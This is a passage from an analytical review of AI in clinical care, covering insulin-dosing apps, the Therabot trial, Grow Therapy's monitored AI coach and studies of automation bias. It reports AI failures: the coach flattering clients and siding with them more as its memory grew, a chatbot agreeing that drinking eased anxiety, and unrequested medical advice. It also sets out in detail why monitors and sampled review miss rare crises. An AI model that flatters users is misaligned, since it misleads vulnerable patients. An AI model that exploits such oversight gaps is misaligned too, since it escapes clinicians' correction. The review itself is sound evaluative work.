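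One group received an Amazon smart speaker with an Alexa application that the researchers had built. Each patient's clinician first chose a protocol with a starting dose, a target range and instructions for adjusting the dose. The patient then checked in every day for about two minutes, reported her fasting glucose and recent insulin use, and heard her updated dose. The comparison group received usual care from their own clinicians, plus an online log and a smart speaker that reminded them to fill it in.

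After eight weeks, 13 of the 16 patients with the application (81%) had their fasting glucose under control, compared with 4 of 16 in usual care (25%). The median time to an optimal dose was 15 days with the application and more than 56 days, the length of the trial, in usual care. Patients with the application took 83% of their insulin as instructed, compared with 50% in usual care, but these figures come from patients' own logs, where a missing entry could mean a missed dose or a dose taken but not logged.

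Those differences are large for such a small trial. The most likely explanation is that the dose changed more often with the application, an average of 7.3 times compared with 1.6 without it. Usual care was also a weak comparator, since fasting glucose in that group rose by 23 mg/dL. Nayak and colleagues acknowledge that this may have exaggerated the benefit. But the rise also shows why waiting for a clinician has its own risks, and any harm from an occasional misheard reading has to be weighed against months on the wrong dose.

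The trial provides little evidence about rare harms. Neither group had a severe episode of hypoglycaemia, and there were 11 milder episodes with the application and 10 without. Even if 17% of such patients had a severe episode within eight weeks, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in a group of 16.

These results apply only partly to UpDoc. The trial's application was rules-based and deterministic throughout, with no language model. The trial therefore supports UpDoc's frequent dose adjustment by a fixed rule that a clinician has approved, but it did not test having a language model talk with patients. Alexa could presumably mishear a number too, but the paper does not report how often it did. UpDoc also handles mealtime and mixed insulins, which the trial did not include.

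### When the model writes the software

A language model can also work from the clinician's words instead of the patient's. In *Clinician-Directed Large Language Model Software Generation for Therapeutic Interventions in Physical Rehabilitation*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2025) had therapists describe arm exercises in ordinary language. A model turned each description into a program that gave the patient instructions and used cameras and motion sensors to check whether she had followed them.

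The study involved 20 physical and occupational therapists and one standardised patient, a person who followed a script to simulate a weak right arm. The therapists designed 40 exercise programmes containing 398 instructions. The software delivered 397 as prescribed, and the exception was a harmless repetition. The researchers estimated that a conventional app, in which therapists pick an exercise and adjust a few settings, could have accommodated only 22 of the 40 programmes. The others needed changes such as an alternative movement if an object was too heavy.

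Monitoring was less reliable. Before each session, the therapist marked which steps the patient should deliberately leave unfinished. The software judged 88.4% of the steps correctly and made 46 mistakes. Most came from the computer vision, but for 10 instructions the model's code, which nobody checked by hand before it ran, tested for conditions the therapist had never specified.

Eighteen of the 20 therapists thought the software posed no greater risk of injury than a paper worksheet. The other two worried mainly about pacing. If the program fails to detect that a patient has held an object in the air long enough, she may keep holding it and strain a muscle.

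In both systems the clinician makes the treatment decision and the model translates. But a misheard reading enters UpDoc's calculation once, whereas a faulty condition in a generated program applies every time the patient exercises, until somebody notices. Therapists can easily check the spoken instructions, but few could find the fault in the code. This would be a serious weakness for insulin. A clinician might dictate a rule for raising the dose, and the model might add a requirement that the patient has logged every meal. A patient who never logs breakfast would then stay on too little insulin, with no error message. UpDoc avoids this by having clinicians configure the rule in a portal, which gives them less of the flexibility that the therapists valued.

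### Moving the boundary

Steptoe expects later companies to let the model make a little more of the decision with each product. Others may keep the fixed calculation and reduce the clinician's role. DreaMed Diabetes' *DreaMed Receives FDA Clearance for MODI* (2026) announced an insulin app that does not require a clinician to configure the initial settings or approve each dose. MODI, which The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli startup develops injection-based diabetes app, receives FDA clearance* describes as a prescription app, takes its glucose readings from a continuous monitor. It should be less likely than UpDoc to use misheard numbers, but it has no individual plan from a clinician to limit its recommendations.

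The US government is paying for systems that are more autonomous than UpDoc. According to TechTarget's *ARPA-H selects 6 teams for agentic cardiovascular AI program*, a federal health research agency has commissioned AI agents that can adjust heart patients' medication, diet and exercise without a cardiologist's oversight. Three companies are building them and must apply to the FDA within 24 months.

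One of the three, Atman Health (2026), divides the work the same way UpDoc does. Its language model talks to patients and interprets their records, while a deterministic engine with more than 9,000 clinical criteria makes the decisions. Atman's chief medical officer, Rahul Deo, argues that a physician must be able to ask what the system checked and whether it reaches the same answer every time. The engine can meet that demand, but it depends on what the model extracts from the records. If the model misreads a potassium result, the engine will apply its criteria to the wrong number.

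UpDoc, another of the three, announced in September that Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA had joined its project (UpDoc, 2026). According to TechTarget, clinician-built rules will check every action the agent proposes against approved protocols. In the diabetes app, by contrast, a rule calculates the dose itself. A check on the agent's proposals can reject a dose above the permitted maximum, but it is less likely to catch a permitted increase for a patient who needed a decrease, unless somebody has written a rule for that situation and the agent has recorded the patient's condition correctly.

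## Therabot: a clinical trial of a generative therapy chatbot

Therabot is a smartphone app in which a language model conducts the therapy. In UpDoc a fixed rule sets the dose, but Therabot's model writes the treatment as it goes, and patients see its replies before any clinician does. Nicholas Jacobson, an associate professor of biomedical data science and psychiatry at Dartmouth College, has led its development since 2019. In March 2025 his team published a clinical trial of Therabot, which Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) describes as the first of a generative therapy chatbot. Depression, anxiety and concerns about weight improved more in people who used Therabot than in people on a waiting list. But staff read Therabot's replies throughout the trial and had to step in 28 times.

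### Training on simulated therapy

Jacobson's early training material mostly taught the model clichés. According to MedPath's *First Clinical Trial Shows AI Therapy Bot Effective for Depression and Anxiety*, he got a lot of "hmm-hmms" and "go ons", and then "Your problems stem from your relationship with your mother". The team turned to simulated CBT dialogues that its own experts wrote, as Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports. This was slow work. Over five and a half years, more than 100 people put over 100,000 hours into Therabot, according to Tomasi (2025), in *Can AI Chatbots Help With Mental Health Treatment?*

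The developers fine-tuned a language model on these dialogues, which means they trained it further on a smaller set of examples so that its replies would resemble them. When a user writes, the software sends the model a prompt along with the conversation so far and the new message, and the model generates a reply. Users can start a conversation at any hour or respond to a notification.

The experts therefore control what Therabot writes only indirectly. Tessa's original developers could rewrite a bad message, but Therabot's experts wrote only examples. These make good replies more likely, but the model can still write a reply unlike any of them. The advantage is that Therabot can respond to what a user brings up in the middle of an exercise, such as her divorce.

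When a conversation becomes high-risk, Therabot continues it and attempts a crisis intervention, according to CrisisTalk. A flashing button offers a direct connection to emergency services and crisis lines, and a member of Therabot's care team calls or texts the user to assess the danger. In such conversations, general-purpose assistants have usually stopped and displayed a prepared message. Jacobson told Hepburn, in *AI and Mental Health*, that his team had chosen not to shut the conversation down and had written much of the training data for such moments.

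There is a good case for continuing the chat, since a person who has just admitted to suicidal thoughts may take a sudden end to it as a rejection. But the model then keeps generating replies when a bad one could do the most damage. The design is much easier to defend if the care team does call the person.

### What the trial found

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) describes a trial of 210 adults recruited across the United States through advertisements on Meta's platforms. The participants had clinically significant symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety disorder, or a high risk of an eating disorder, and many had more than one of these. The researchers randomly assigned 106 of them to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it without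 prompts for another four.

Depression scores on the PHQ-9, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, fell by 6.13 points in four weeks with Therabot and by 2.63 on the waiting list. After eight weeks, they had fallen by 7.93 and 4.22. Researchers usually regard a drop of 5 points as meaningful for a patient, so the average Therabot user improved noticeably. However, the waiting-list group improved by more than half as much over the eight weeks. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports a "51% reduction in depressive symptoms", but this figure describes the Therabot group alone, so it includes any recovery that would have happened without the chatbot.

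National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, an appraisal of the paper, reports effect sizes for anxiety and weight concerns. An effect size expresses the gap between two groups in standard deviations, and by convention 0.8 is large. The effect on anxiety was 0.84 at four weeks and 0.79 at eight. The effect on weight concerns was 0.82 at four weeks and 0.63 at eight, though the last estimate is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.18). These effects are far larger than the scripted Tessa's effect of about 0.2 on similar concerns.

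Heinz and colleagues report that 95% of participants with access to Therabot used it, for an average of 6.18 hours and 260 messages. Message counts ranged from 1 to 1,557. Seven of the 210 participants dropped out over the eight weeks, which is unusually few for a trial of an app.

Users rated their therapeutic alliance with Therabot, meaning the sense of trust and shared purpose between patient and therapist, at 3.59 out of 5 on average. Heinz and colleagues consider this comparable to ratings from patients in outpatient psychotherapy. Those patients came from a separate sample, so the trial did not directly compare Therabot with a human therapist. Users can also give bad therapy a good rating, since they might well feel understood by replies as agreeable as Glow's.

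The National Elf Service appraisal gives other reasons for caution. About 27% of participants were already receiving treatment, and 17 had both medication and psychotherapy. Participants were well educated and had volunteered to try a chatbot. They also knew whether they had received it, and people pleased to get the new treatment may report their symptoms more favourably.

### Twenty-eight interventions

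Trained staff were on the loop, reviewing all of Therabot's replies after it had sent them. If a reply was inappropriate, they contacted the participant to correct it. Heinz and colleagues report 13 such corrections, for example when Therabot gave medical advice. Staff also intervened 15 times because of safety concerns, such as an expression of suicidal thoughts.

Staff made 13 corrections, a rate that is much lower per message than per user. The 106 users sent about 260 messages each, or 27,500 in total. If Therabot answered each message once, staff corrected roughly one reply in 2,100, or 0.05%. That is about half the 0.1% that Tessa's vendor cited in its defence, although the two figures probably count different things. If each correction involved a different user, about one person in eight received a reply bad enough for staff to contact them. The rate per user matters more to patients,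 because each has hundreds of exchanges with the chatbot and a single bad reply can cause harm.

Staff contact probably explains little of the average improvement. Staff made at most 28 contacts for these reasons among 106 people, and so few contacts are unlikely to have produced a gap of 3.5 points on the PHQ-9 across the whole group. The trial is therefore reasonable evidence that conversations with Therabot relieve symptoms.

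The trial does not show that Therabot is safe without human oversight, because staff were supporting every participant who used it. The 15 people who alarmed the reviewers (or fewer, if someone needed help twice) might have been fine with only the chatbot and the emergency button, or one of them might have died. The results cannot show which, because no group used Therabot without human review, and such a group would have been hard to justify ethically. A company that sold the chatbot without the care team could not honestly cite these results as proof of safety.

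Jacobson's team seems to agree. According to Dartmouth, the researchers caution that generative platforms without clinician oversight can become dangerous to users in a crisis.

When messages are reviewed only after they are sent, a user can also act on bad advice before anyone corrects it. Suppose Therabot tells a user late at night that it would be reasonable to skip her antidepressant for a few days. If a reviewer reads this the next morning and calls her, she has missed one dose. If the reviewer reads it after a long weekend, she may have missed four. A study that reports only the number of corrections omits this delay, which determines how much harm they can prevent.

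The time this supervision takes grows with the number of users. If a reviewer needed ten seconds per reply, the trial would have required about 77 hours of reading. With 100,000 users, each sending as many messages as a trial participant, review would take about 72,000 hours, or the full-time work of more than 200 people for eight weeks. Staff at a service of that size would have to choose which conversations to read, and the service's safety would depend on how well they chose.

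### Harms too rare for a small trial

A trial with 106 users is too small to reveal rare harms. If a therapy chatbot led one user in 1,000 to serious self-harm, researchers would need about 3,000 users to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

Trials of that size are possible. HealthDay's *Digital Therapy App Improves Mental Health of College Students* (2026) reports that Michelle Newman and colleagues randomised 6,205 students at 26 US universities to a guided self-help app based on CBT or to a referral to their college's own services. They followed the students for two years, and the app reduced the odds of having a mental disorder by about a fifth. Researchers could in principle test a generative chatbot in the same way, though a trial that large would need many people to supervise it.

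Researchers who count harms in a trial must also decide what caused them, which can be difficult. HealthDay's *Therapist-Led Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Aids Depression* (2026) describes a British trial of therapist-led CBT by instant message. The trial randomised 334 adults with depression and recorded 12 serious adverse events in the therapy group and two under usual care. The investigators judged none of them definitely or probably related to the therapy. They may be right, because patients who write to a therapist every week have more opportunities to mention that they have hurt themselves, and more of their crises may therefore have been recorded. But the numbers alone don't rule out that the therapy upset some people.

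This problem is worse in the Therabot trial, where staff read the messages people sent to the chatbot, but the waiting-list group had no chatbot to write to. People in that group may have had suicidal thoughts just as often. The 15 safety interventions therefore show that some crises occurred while people were using Therabot, but not whether it made crises more or less common.

### Beyond the waiting list

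A waiting-list group does show how much improvement to expect without treatment. This matters because depression often lifts by itself and people tend to sign up for trials when they feel worst. Studies without a comparison group cannot separate this improvement from the effect of treatment. For instance, Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed 305 adults who used a chatbot from the company Slingshot AI. Because the study had no comparison group, it can show whether people will use the product but not whether it made them better.

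Comparison with a waiting list doesn't show which part of the treatment worked. Besides generated conversation, Therabot's users received daily prompts, a new app, a reason to reflect on their mood and the expectation of getting better. A notebook with a daily reminder might have achieved some of the same effect. Waiting lists remain common, though. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used one to test the wellbeing app Flourish with 486 students for six weeks. Two of the six authors work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third holds shares in it.

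An active comparison gives the other group something plausible to use. Limbic, another maker of therapy software, gave the comparison group digital CBT workbooks in a trial with 540 adults (*Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*). The cleanest way to isolate the effect of generative AI is to compare a chatbot with a scripted version of itself. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* reports such a trial, in which 160 adults used either the rule-based chatbot Woebot or the same programme with generative elements. Because both groups talked to Woebot, the researchers could keep them from knowing which version they had. This is impossible with a waiting list. However, the trial lasted only two weeks and mainly concerned safety and user experience.

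In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomised 185 adults to a generative chatbot for solution-focused therapy, to ChatGPT, or to questionnaires alone. Both chatbots reduced depression more than the questionnaires did, but neither had a significant effect on anxiety or wellbeing. The therapy chatbot did not do significantly better than ChatGPT, though with about 60 people in each group, the trial could have missed a modest advantage. Developers who spend years on therapeutic training data would still want evidence of such an advantage, and no published trial of this kind has yet compared Therabot with a general chatbot.

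In *GenAI-DBT*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 45 university students the same lessons in mindfulness skills from DBT, the therapy that Glow teaches. One group had web pages and videos, a second had these and a general chatbot, and a third used GenAI-DBT, a chatbot that retrieves passages from a curated DBT collection, sets practice scenarios and gives feedback. Wang and colleagues had suggested a similar collection for Glow.

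After 30 days, the groups did not differ significantly in mindfulness, emotion regulation or mood. With about 14 people per group, the study was likely to detect only a very large difference. Students kept to the practice schedule in 71% of weeks with GenAI-DBT, 53% with the web pages and 42% with the general chatbot, so adding an unstructured chatbot didn't seem to help. The messages of GenAI-DBT users also became more positive in tone over a session than those of general chatbot users, but as Ye and colleagues point out, this measures wording, not how the writer feels.

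The pilot is even less informative about safety. Ye and colleagues excluded anyone with moderately severe depression or any sign of suicidal thoughts and sent them information about other help. This was responsible, but it meant the pilot left out the people for whom a bad reply would be most dangerous.

### Comparisons with human care

*Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (2026), the largest recent trial, tested Kai, a platform that guides users through exercises from CBT and related therapies. Anat Shoshani of Reichman University in Israel and her colleagues randomised 995 students in psychological distress, of whom 336 received Kai for 12 weeks, 331 attended human-led group therapy and 328 were put on a waiting list, according to ReachMD. NEWSru.co.il's *ИИ-терапевт в кармане* reports that the platform scanned conversations for signs of crisis and alerted a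 specialist on the support team if it found an acute one.

At the end, anxiety was 2.17 points lower with Kai than with group therapy on the GAD-7, a scale from 0 to 21. But Vidal's *Bénéfices d'une IA conversationnelle sur les symptômes anxieux et le bienêtre d'étudiants* reports that students with Kai improved by only about one point, from 7.27 to 6.28. The rest of the gap arose because anxiety rose in the other two groups, during a war. Kai's advantage over the waiting list was almost identical, at 2.15 points, which suggests that the group therapy did nothing for anxiety. That therapy consisted of weekly sessions with about 20 students to one psychologist, and Kai's advantage might have been smaller against individual therapy. The difference in depression was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for other variables.

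The trial also excluded students with suicidal thoughts and those already in treatment. "Conversational AI" can include scripted systems, so it is unclear how much of Kai's effect came from generated text.

*AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms* describes a more tightly controlled comparison with human therapists, in which the researchers opened access to the chatbot only during scheduled sessions. This made the comparison fairer, but it removed round-the-clock availability, supposedly a chatbot's main attraction, along with the risk of unsupervised late-night conversations. The chatbot ran on an October 2023 version of GPT-3.5, so a newer model might do better or worse.

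### Null results and pooled evidence

*AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) reports that access to a generative chatbot did not reduce anxiety or depression in new and expectant mothers over a year. *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression* (Shroff, 2026) also reports a null result in this group, probably from the same trial. A year is much longer than Therabot's eight weeks, and a chatbot that helps for a month may lose its appeal by the third month. Reminders to use the app may also matter, and Therabot sent them daily.

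A meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials found a much smaller average effect than the Therabot trial. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) reports that generative chatbots reduced depression by 0.21 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.41). When the researchers used a more cautious method of combining the trials, the interval included zero. The effect on anxiety, 0.14, was not statistically significant. Fourteen of the 20 trials had a high risk of bias, few followed patients beyond three months, and most reported little about safety.

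Small trials that find no difference do not establish that two treatments are equally good, so Yesil goes too far in inferring that simpler rule-based programmes achieve equivalent results. An average over such varied trials is also hard to apply to any one product. An earlier review, *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools*, includes a trial in which surgical patients asked ChatGPT about their anaesthetic and another in which students practised speaking English. Both measured anxiety, but a psychiatrist can learn little from either about treating depression with Therabot. The small average effect is a good reason to doubt that generated conversation is therapeutic in itself, but a weaker reason to doubt Therabot's result, because a large team trained that chatbot for years.

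No second trial of Therabot has been published yet. According to Dartmouth, the chatbot was still in beta testing in July 2026, and several trials in clinical settings were finishing or about to begin. Jacobson and Michael Heinz, first author on the 2025 paper, have founded a company, Therabot Labs, to bring it to patients with clinical monitoring. The new trials would be most useful if they compared Therabot with a scripted CBT app and recorded what the chatbot and the emergency button had achieved in each crisis before staff called.

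## Grow Therapy's AI coach: monitoring conversations instead of approving each reply

In the Therabot trial, staff read every reply after the app had sent it. Grow Therapy, a US company that connects patients with more than 25,000 licensed clinicians, has an AI coach that talks to therapy clients between sessions. The coach has too many conversations for staff to read every reply, so software helps select which ones the company's clinicians read. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes how Grow oversaw 352,649 of these conversations over ten months.

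Clients use the coach to practise skills from therapy, prepare for the next session or talk through a bad day. A fifth of the conversations are about relationships, according to Grow Therapy's (2026) launch announcement. Only adults with a current or recent therapy appointment can use the coach, and Grow does not offer it in Illinois or Nevada, where the law restricts AI therapy.

The coach composes its own replies, as Therabot does, but Grow presents it as coaching, not treatment. Its instructions forbid it to diagnose, recommend medication, change a treatment plan, guide a client through trauma or handle a crisis. Coaching and therapy still sometimes overlap. In Scult and colleagues' mock example of good coaching, a student feels like a failure with any grade below an A, and the coach asks what a B would mean about them. The automated evaluator identifies this as good use of cognitive restructuring,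 a standard CBT technique.

### Three layers of checks

The first layer comes before use, when psychologists wrote the coach's instructions and a set of test conversations. In one test, which can detect drift, a simulated client asks for help with anxiety and gradually reveals that they are taking extra doses of a prescribed drug. A separate language model scores the coach's performance, and clinicians compare a sample of its scores with their own. In the last stage of testing, Grow gives a new version to some real clients while others keep the old one.

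The second layer works during the conversation. While the coach composes a reply, another language model checks the client's message for signs of suicidal thoughts, self-harm, psychosis, partner violence or a medical emergency. If the concern is moderate, the coach asks about the client's safety and suggests resources. If it is serious, the app pauses the conversation, displays crisis lines and alerts the therapist through her online portal. The coach stays off until the therapist restores it. After a false alarm, the company's own clinicians can also restore it, according to Smalley in *Building coach*, an article by Grow's engineers.

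Grow Therapy's *Coach*, a help page for therapists, makes clear that nobody reads the conversations live. A therapist may therefore learn of a crisis only when she next opens the portal. Therabot's care team called or texted the user in such cases, but Grow does not describe doing this.

The safety model checks the client's messages for signs of danger, so it would probably miss the main failure found in Glow, where the chatbot agreed that drinking to get through anxiety made sense. Most checking of the coach's replies happens in the third layer, where another automated evaluator scores every conversation for qualities such as empathy, safety and effectiveness. Licensed psychologists and social workers then read some of the conversations, giving priority to safety alerts. They read a larger share of low-scoring and unusually long conversations, and a random sample of the rest.

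Therapists can normally read everything their clients write to the coach. But a client can switch on a private mode, in which the therapist sees only the messages the software flags as possible safety concerns. If the software misses a crisis in this mode, the therapist cannot discover it by reading the conversation.

### Two corrections

Scult and colleagues give two examples of faults that reviewers found and the company corrected. In the first, the safety model was sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis resources they did not need. Grow adjusted the thresholds. Scult and colleagues report fewer false alarms with no loss in detecting real danger, but they give no figures for either.

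The second fault was excessive agreement. When clients complained about other people, the coach tended to take their side instead of helping them consider their own part in the conflict. The reviewers traced this partly to the coach's memory, because with a longer history it adopted more of the client's framing and echoed their feelings more. Grow shortened the history available to the model, and the coach's scores for avoiding flattery improved, again by an unstated amount.

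This is useful evidence that a chatbot can drift as its history with a client grows. Glow's second agent seemed to benefit from memory, but it worked from a structured record, while the coach reread the client's own account of who was to blame.

### What the company's figures show

Human reviewers confirmed problems about four times as often in conversations the software had rated lower quality as in the others. Scult and colleagues conclude that the software captures a substantial proportion of the problems, but the ratio alone cannot establish this. If the software flagged 10,000 of 100,000 conversations, and 8% of those and 2% of the rest had a real problem, it would catch 800 poor conversations and miss 1,800. The proportion caught also depends on how many conversations the software flags, which the paper does not report.

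The paper also does not report whether reviewers could see the automated score before giving their own. If they could, some of the agreement may be due to reviewers deferring to the software.

The automated evaluator also found that clients' language became more positive or hopeful in 61.9% of conversations and showed more motivation or readiness to act in 64.9%. These figures measure wording, so a coach that flatters clients might score well on them. In another of the paper's mock conversations, a client complains about a friend with bipolar disorder, the coach agrees with every complaint, and the client ends up ready to end the friendship. The client had become readier to act, but the evaluator rated the coach's conduct unacceptable in three respects.

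The study had no comparison group and measured no symptoms, so it cannot show whether the coach helps people get better. It also omits the number of crises, the number of conversations that clinicians read, and the rates of missed crises and false alarms. Grow claimed in its launch announcement that the safety system had correctly identified 99% of potential safety concerns "in relevant conversations", but did not give the number of conversations used to calculate this figure. The later paper does not include the 99% figure. A missed crisis can lower such a percentage only if a reviewer finds it.

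Three of the paper's five authors work for Grow, a fourth advises the company and the fifth collaborates with it on research. They disclose this, and the company has been fairly cautious about the benefits. In the white paper *Responsible AI in mental health*, Ramotar, Scult and colleagues (2026) call similar findings about clients' language "early signals, not clinical proof". But an outside group with access to the conversations could better judge how many crises the system misses.

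### Why rare crises are hard to monitor

An invented example shows why those missing figures matter. Suppose 100 of 100,000 conversations involve a crisis, and a detector finds 95% of these but wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| No crisis | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,093 | 97,907 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 alerts (about 4.5%) are real. The detector is accurate by most standards, but crises are so rare that even a small error rate among ordinary conversations produces far more false alerts than real ones. Halving the false alarms would still leave more than nine in ten alerts false.

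Reviewing only the alerts still saves a lot of labour. If a clinician needs ten minutes per conversation, the alerts take about 350 hours to review, or about a month of full-time work for two people, compared with nearly 16,700 hours for all 100,000 conversations. But clinicians would have to be available at night and at weekends if the aim is to reach someone in danger and not just to audit the software.

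Grow spreads this work by sending each alert to the client's own therapist. At the rates in the example, its roughly 35,000 conversations a month would produce about 740 alerts. More than 12,500 of its therapists have a client who uses the coach, so each would receive about one alert every year and a half. That alert would probably be false. The workload is light, but a therapist whose first alert was false may be slower to open the second.

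In the example, false alarms would also interrupt 1,998 clients who were not in crisis and leave them without the coach until someone restored it. Smalley writes that Grow would rather occasionally frustrate a client than miss someone who needs help. That preference is sensible up to a point, but a client who loses the coach after describing a panic attack may leave out the frightening details next time, when they could matter.

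Random sampling does little to find the five crises the detector missed. A 1% sample contains 1,000 conversations and, on average, one of the 100 crises, with a 37% chance of containing none. It has about a 5% chance of including any of the five missed crises. For a 95% chance of finding at least one of the five, clinicians would need to read about 44,000 conversations, which would take more than 7,000 hours.

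The same arithmetic applies to changes such as Grow's adjustment for panic symptoms. If a new threshold lowered detection from 95% to 90%, the number of missed crises would double to ten, and a 1% sample would still have only about a 10% chance of including any of them. Grow can test a new threshold on simulated crises, but only on the kinds of crisis that the testers thought of.

Directing reviewers to suspicious conversations that raised no alert is more efficient. Grow does this with an automated evaluator that scans for concerns the safety model missed. If the evaluator caught 80% of crises, whether or not the safety model had flagged them, it would find four of the five that the safety model missed. But both are language models processing the same text, so both may miss a client who hints at suicide through a metaphor. Random samples are still useful for finding common faults. If the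 coach flatters clients in 5% of conversations, a sample of 1,000 will contain about 50 examples.

### Do human reviewers catch AI mistakes?

Scult and colleagues argue that having a clinician approve every reply could be less safe than monitoring conversations. They cite research in which even highly motivated people struggled to stay alert for rare events for more than 30 minutes. As the AI improves, its errors become rarer, and reviewing its replies becomes more like that task. The argument is plausible, but the cited research is about human performance in general, and Grow did not compare its system with one in which clinicians approve each reply.

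More direct evidence comes from experiments on automation bias, in which doctors receive wrong advice from an AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

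Doctors with the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed ones scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These scores average all six cases, so if the whole loss came from the three with planted errors, the drop in those was about twice as large. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. Every doctor had access to AI advice, so the trial cannot show whether they would have done better without it, but training and the freedom to ignore the advice were not enough to protect them from the errors.

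Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

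AI advice can still improve decisions overall. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 46 dermatology doctors each answered 16 questions, first alone and then after seeing an AI system's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

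When the AI system was wrong and the doctor was right, doctors were much more likely to keep their own answer if they thought none of the sources supported the system's. They kept it in 23 of 25 such cases, compared with 8 of 23 when at least one source seemed to support the system's answer. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign supportive sources at random, so the latter cases may simply have been harder questions on which the wrong answer looked plausible. Even so, the result should concern developers who hope to make review safer by attaching reasons to each draft, because a convincing citation may make the reviewer less likely to object.

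The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in a labelling task. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if doing so took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI. Therapists are in much the same position if they can approve a draft with one click but must rewrite it to reject it.

Some evidence does support human review. *For the record*, a review of speech technology in healthcare, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Those errors were frequent, so the people checking had good reason to pay attention. The review adds that omissions may be particularly hard to spot, because the reader has to notice what is missing. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in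 real clinics, researchers could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. This suggests that the doctors were not simply copying the chatbot's assessments, though it does not show whether they would have noticed a wrong one.

In these experiments, human approval caught some errors but let many others through. None of the experiments involved therapy, where often no single reply is correct. The results also do not show that monitoring is better, since the clinicians who review Grow's conversations can be tired or too trusting as well. Approval at least gives someone a chance to stop a bad reply before the client reads it.

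### Approving messages or answering for the patient

The stricter side of the dispute wants a clinician to read every therapeutic message before the patient does. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, a review that uses gynaecology as its main example, concludes that the evidence on AI-drafted patient messages justifies only a closely supervised study, in which a clinician reviews and edits every draft. Ohu and colleagues argue more broadly that AI should support therapists and not replace them. They point to chatbots that failed to recognise an intention to self-harm when it was expressed in metaphor.

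Kabrel and colleagues would hold a clinician responsible for the patient's care but not for each message. They consider it "neither feasible nor necessary" for therapists to read full transcripts between sessions, and propose weekly AI-written summaries of mood, homework and the main themes. This would save a great deal of time, but omissions are hard to notice in a summary. If the model classed a client's remark about giving away her possessions as unimportant, the summary might omit it, and the therapist would have no reason to look for it.

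The two positions differ more on chat than on slower forms of communication. A message about next week's exercises can reasonably wait for a clinician's approval, because it matters little if it arrives the following afternoon. A client who writes to a coach at two in the morning, unable to sleep after an argument, gets little from a reply that has to wait for approval. Requiring approval would in effect leave such clients without a coach at night, which Scult and colleagues rightly count as a drawback. Some of them would presumably turn to a general chatbot, where no therapist could see the conversation.

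*From Agents to Governance* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches in a list of skills that clinicians need to work with AI. Clinicians would check individual outputs, such as summaries and treatment plans. For AI agents that carry out tasks, they would instead limit what the agents may do and decide in advance when they must stop. In one scenario, the accuracy of a hospital's summarising tool falls below a preset threshold of 95%, and the director restores the previous version. Scult and colleagues describe adjusting the coach in response to reviewers' findings, but they do not mention a level of failure at which Grow would withdraw it.

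The best argument for dividing the work this way is that some mistakes are easier to correct than others. If the coach suggests an unhelpful breathing exercise, the therapist can correct it at the next session, but if it tells a client to stop taking lithium, a correction a week later may come too late. Grow's ban on medication advice therefore makes monitoring much easier to defend. But the ban is an instruction to a language model, which may occasionally break it. A separate filter that held back any reply about changing a dose would be a more reliable safeguard.

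A therapist who is responsible for a client also needs the time and information to act. Ramotar and colleagues write that she retains clinical judgement and authority throughout. She can read the conversations if private mode is off, and she can disable the coach at any time. Grow has not published how often therapists read these conversations or how quickly they respond to alerts. If most therapists check only before the next appointment, a client who triggers an alert on the evening after a session could wait almost a week before the therapist sees it.

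## Limbic Unpacked: AI-led therapy offered before FDA authorisation

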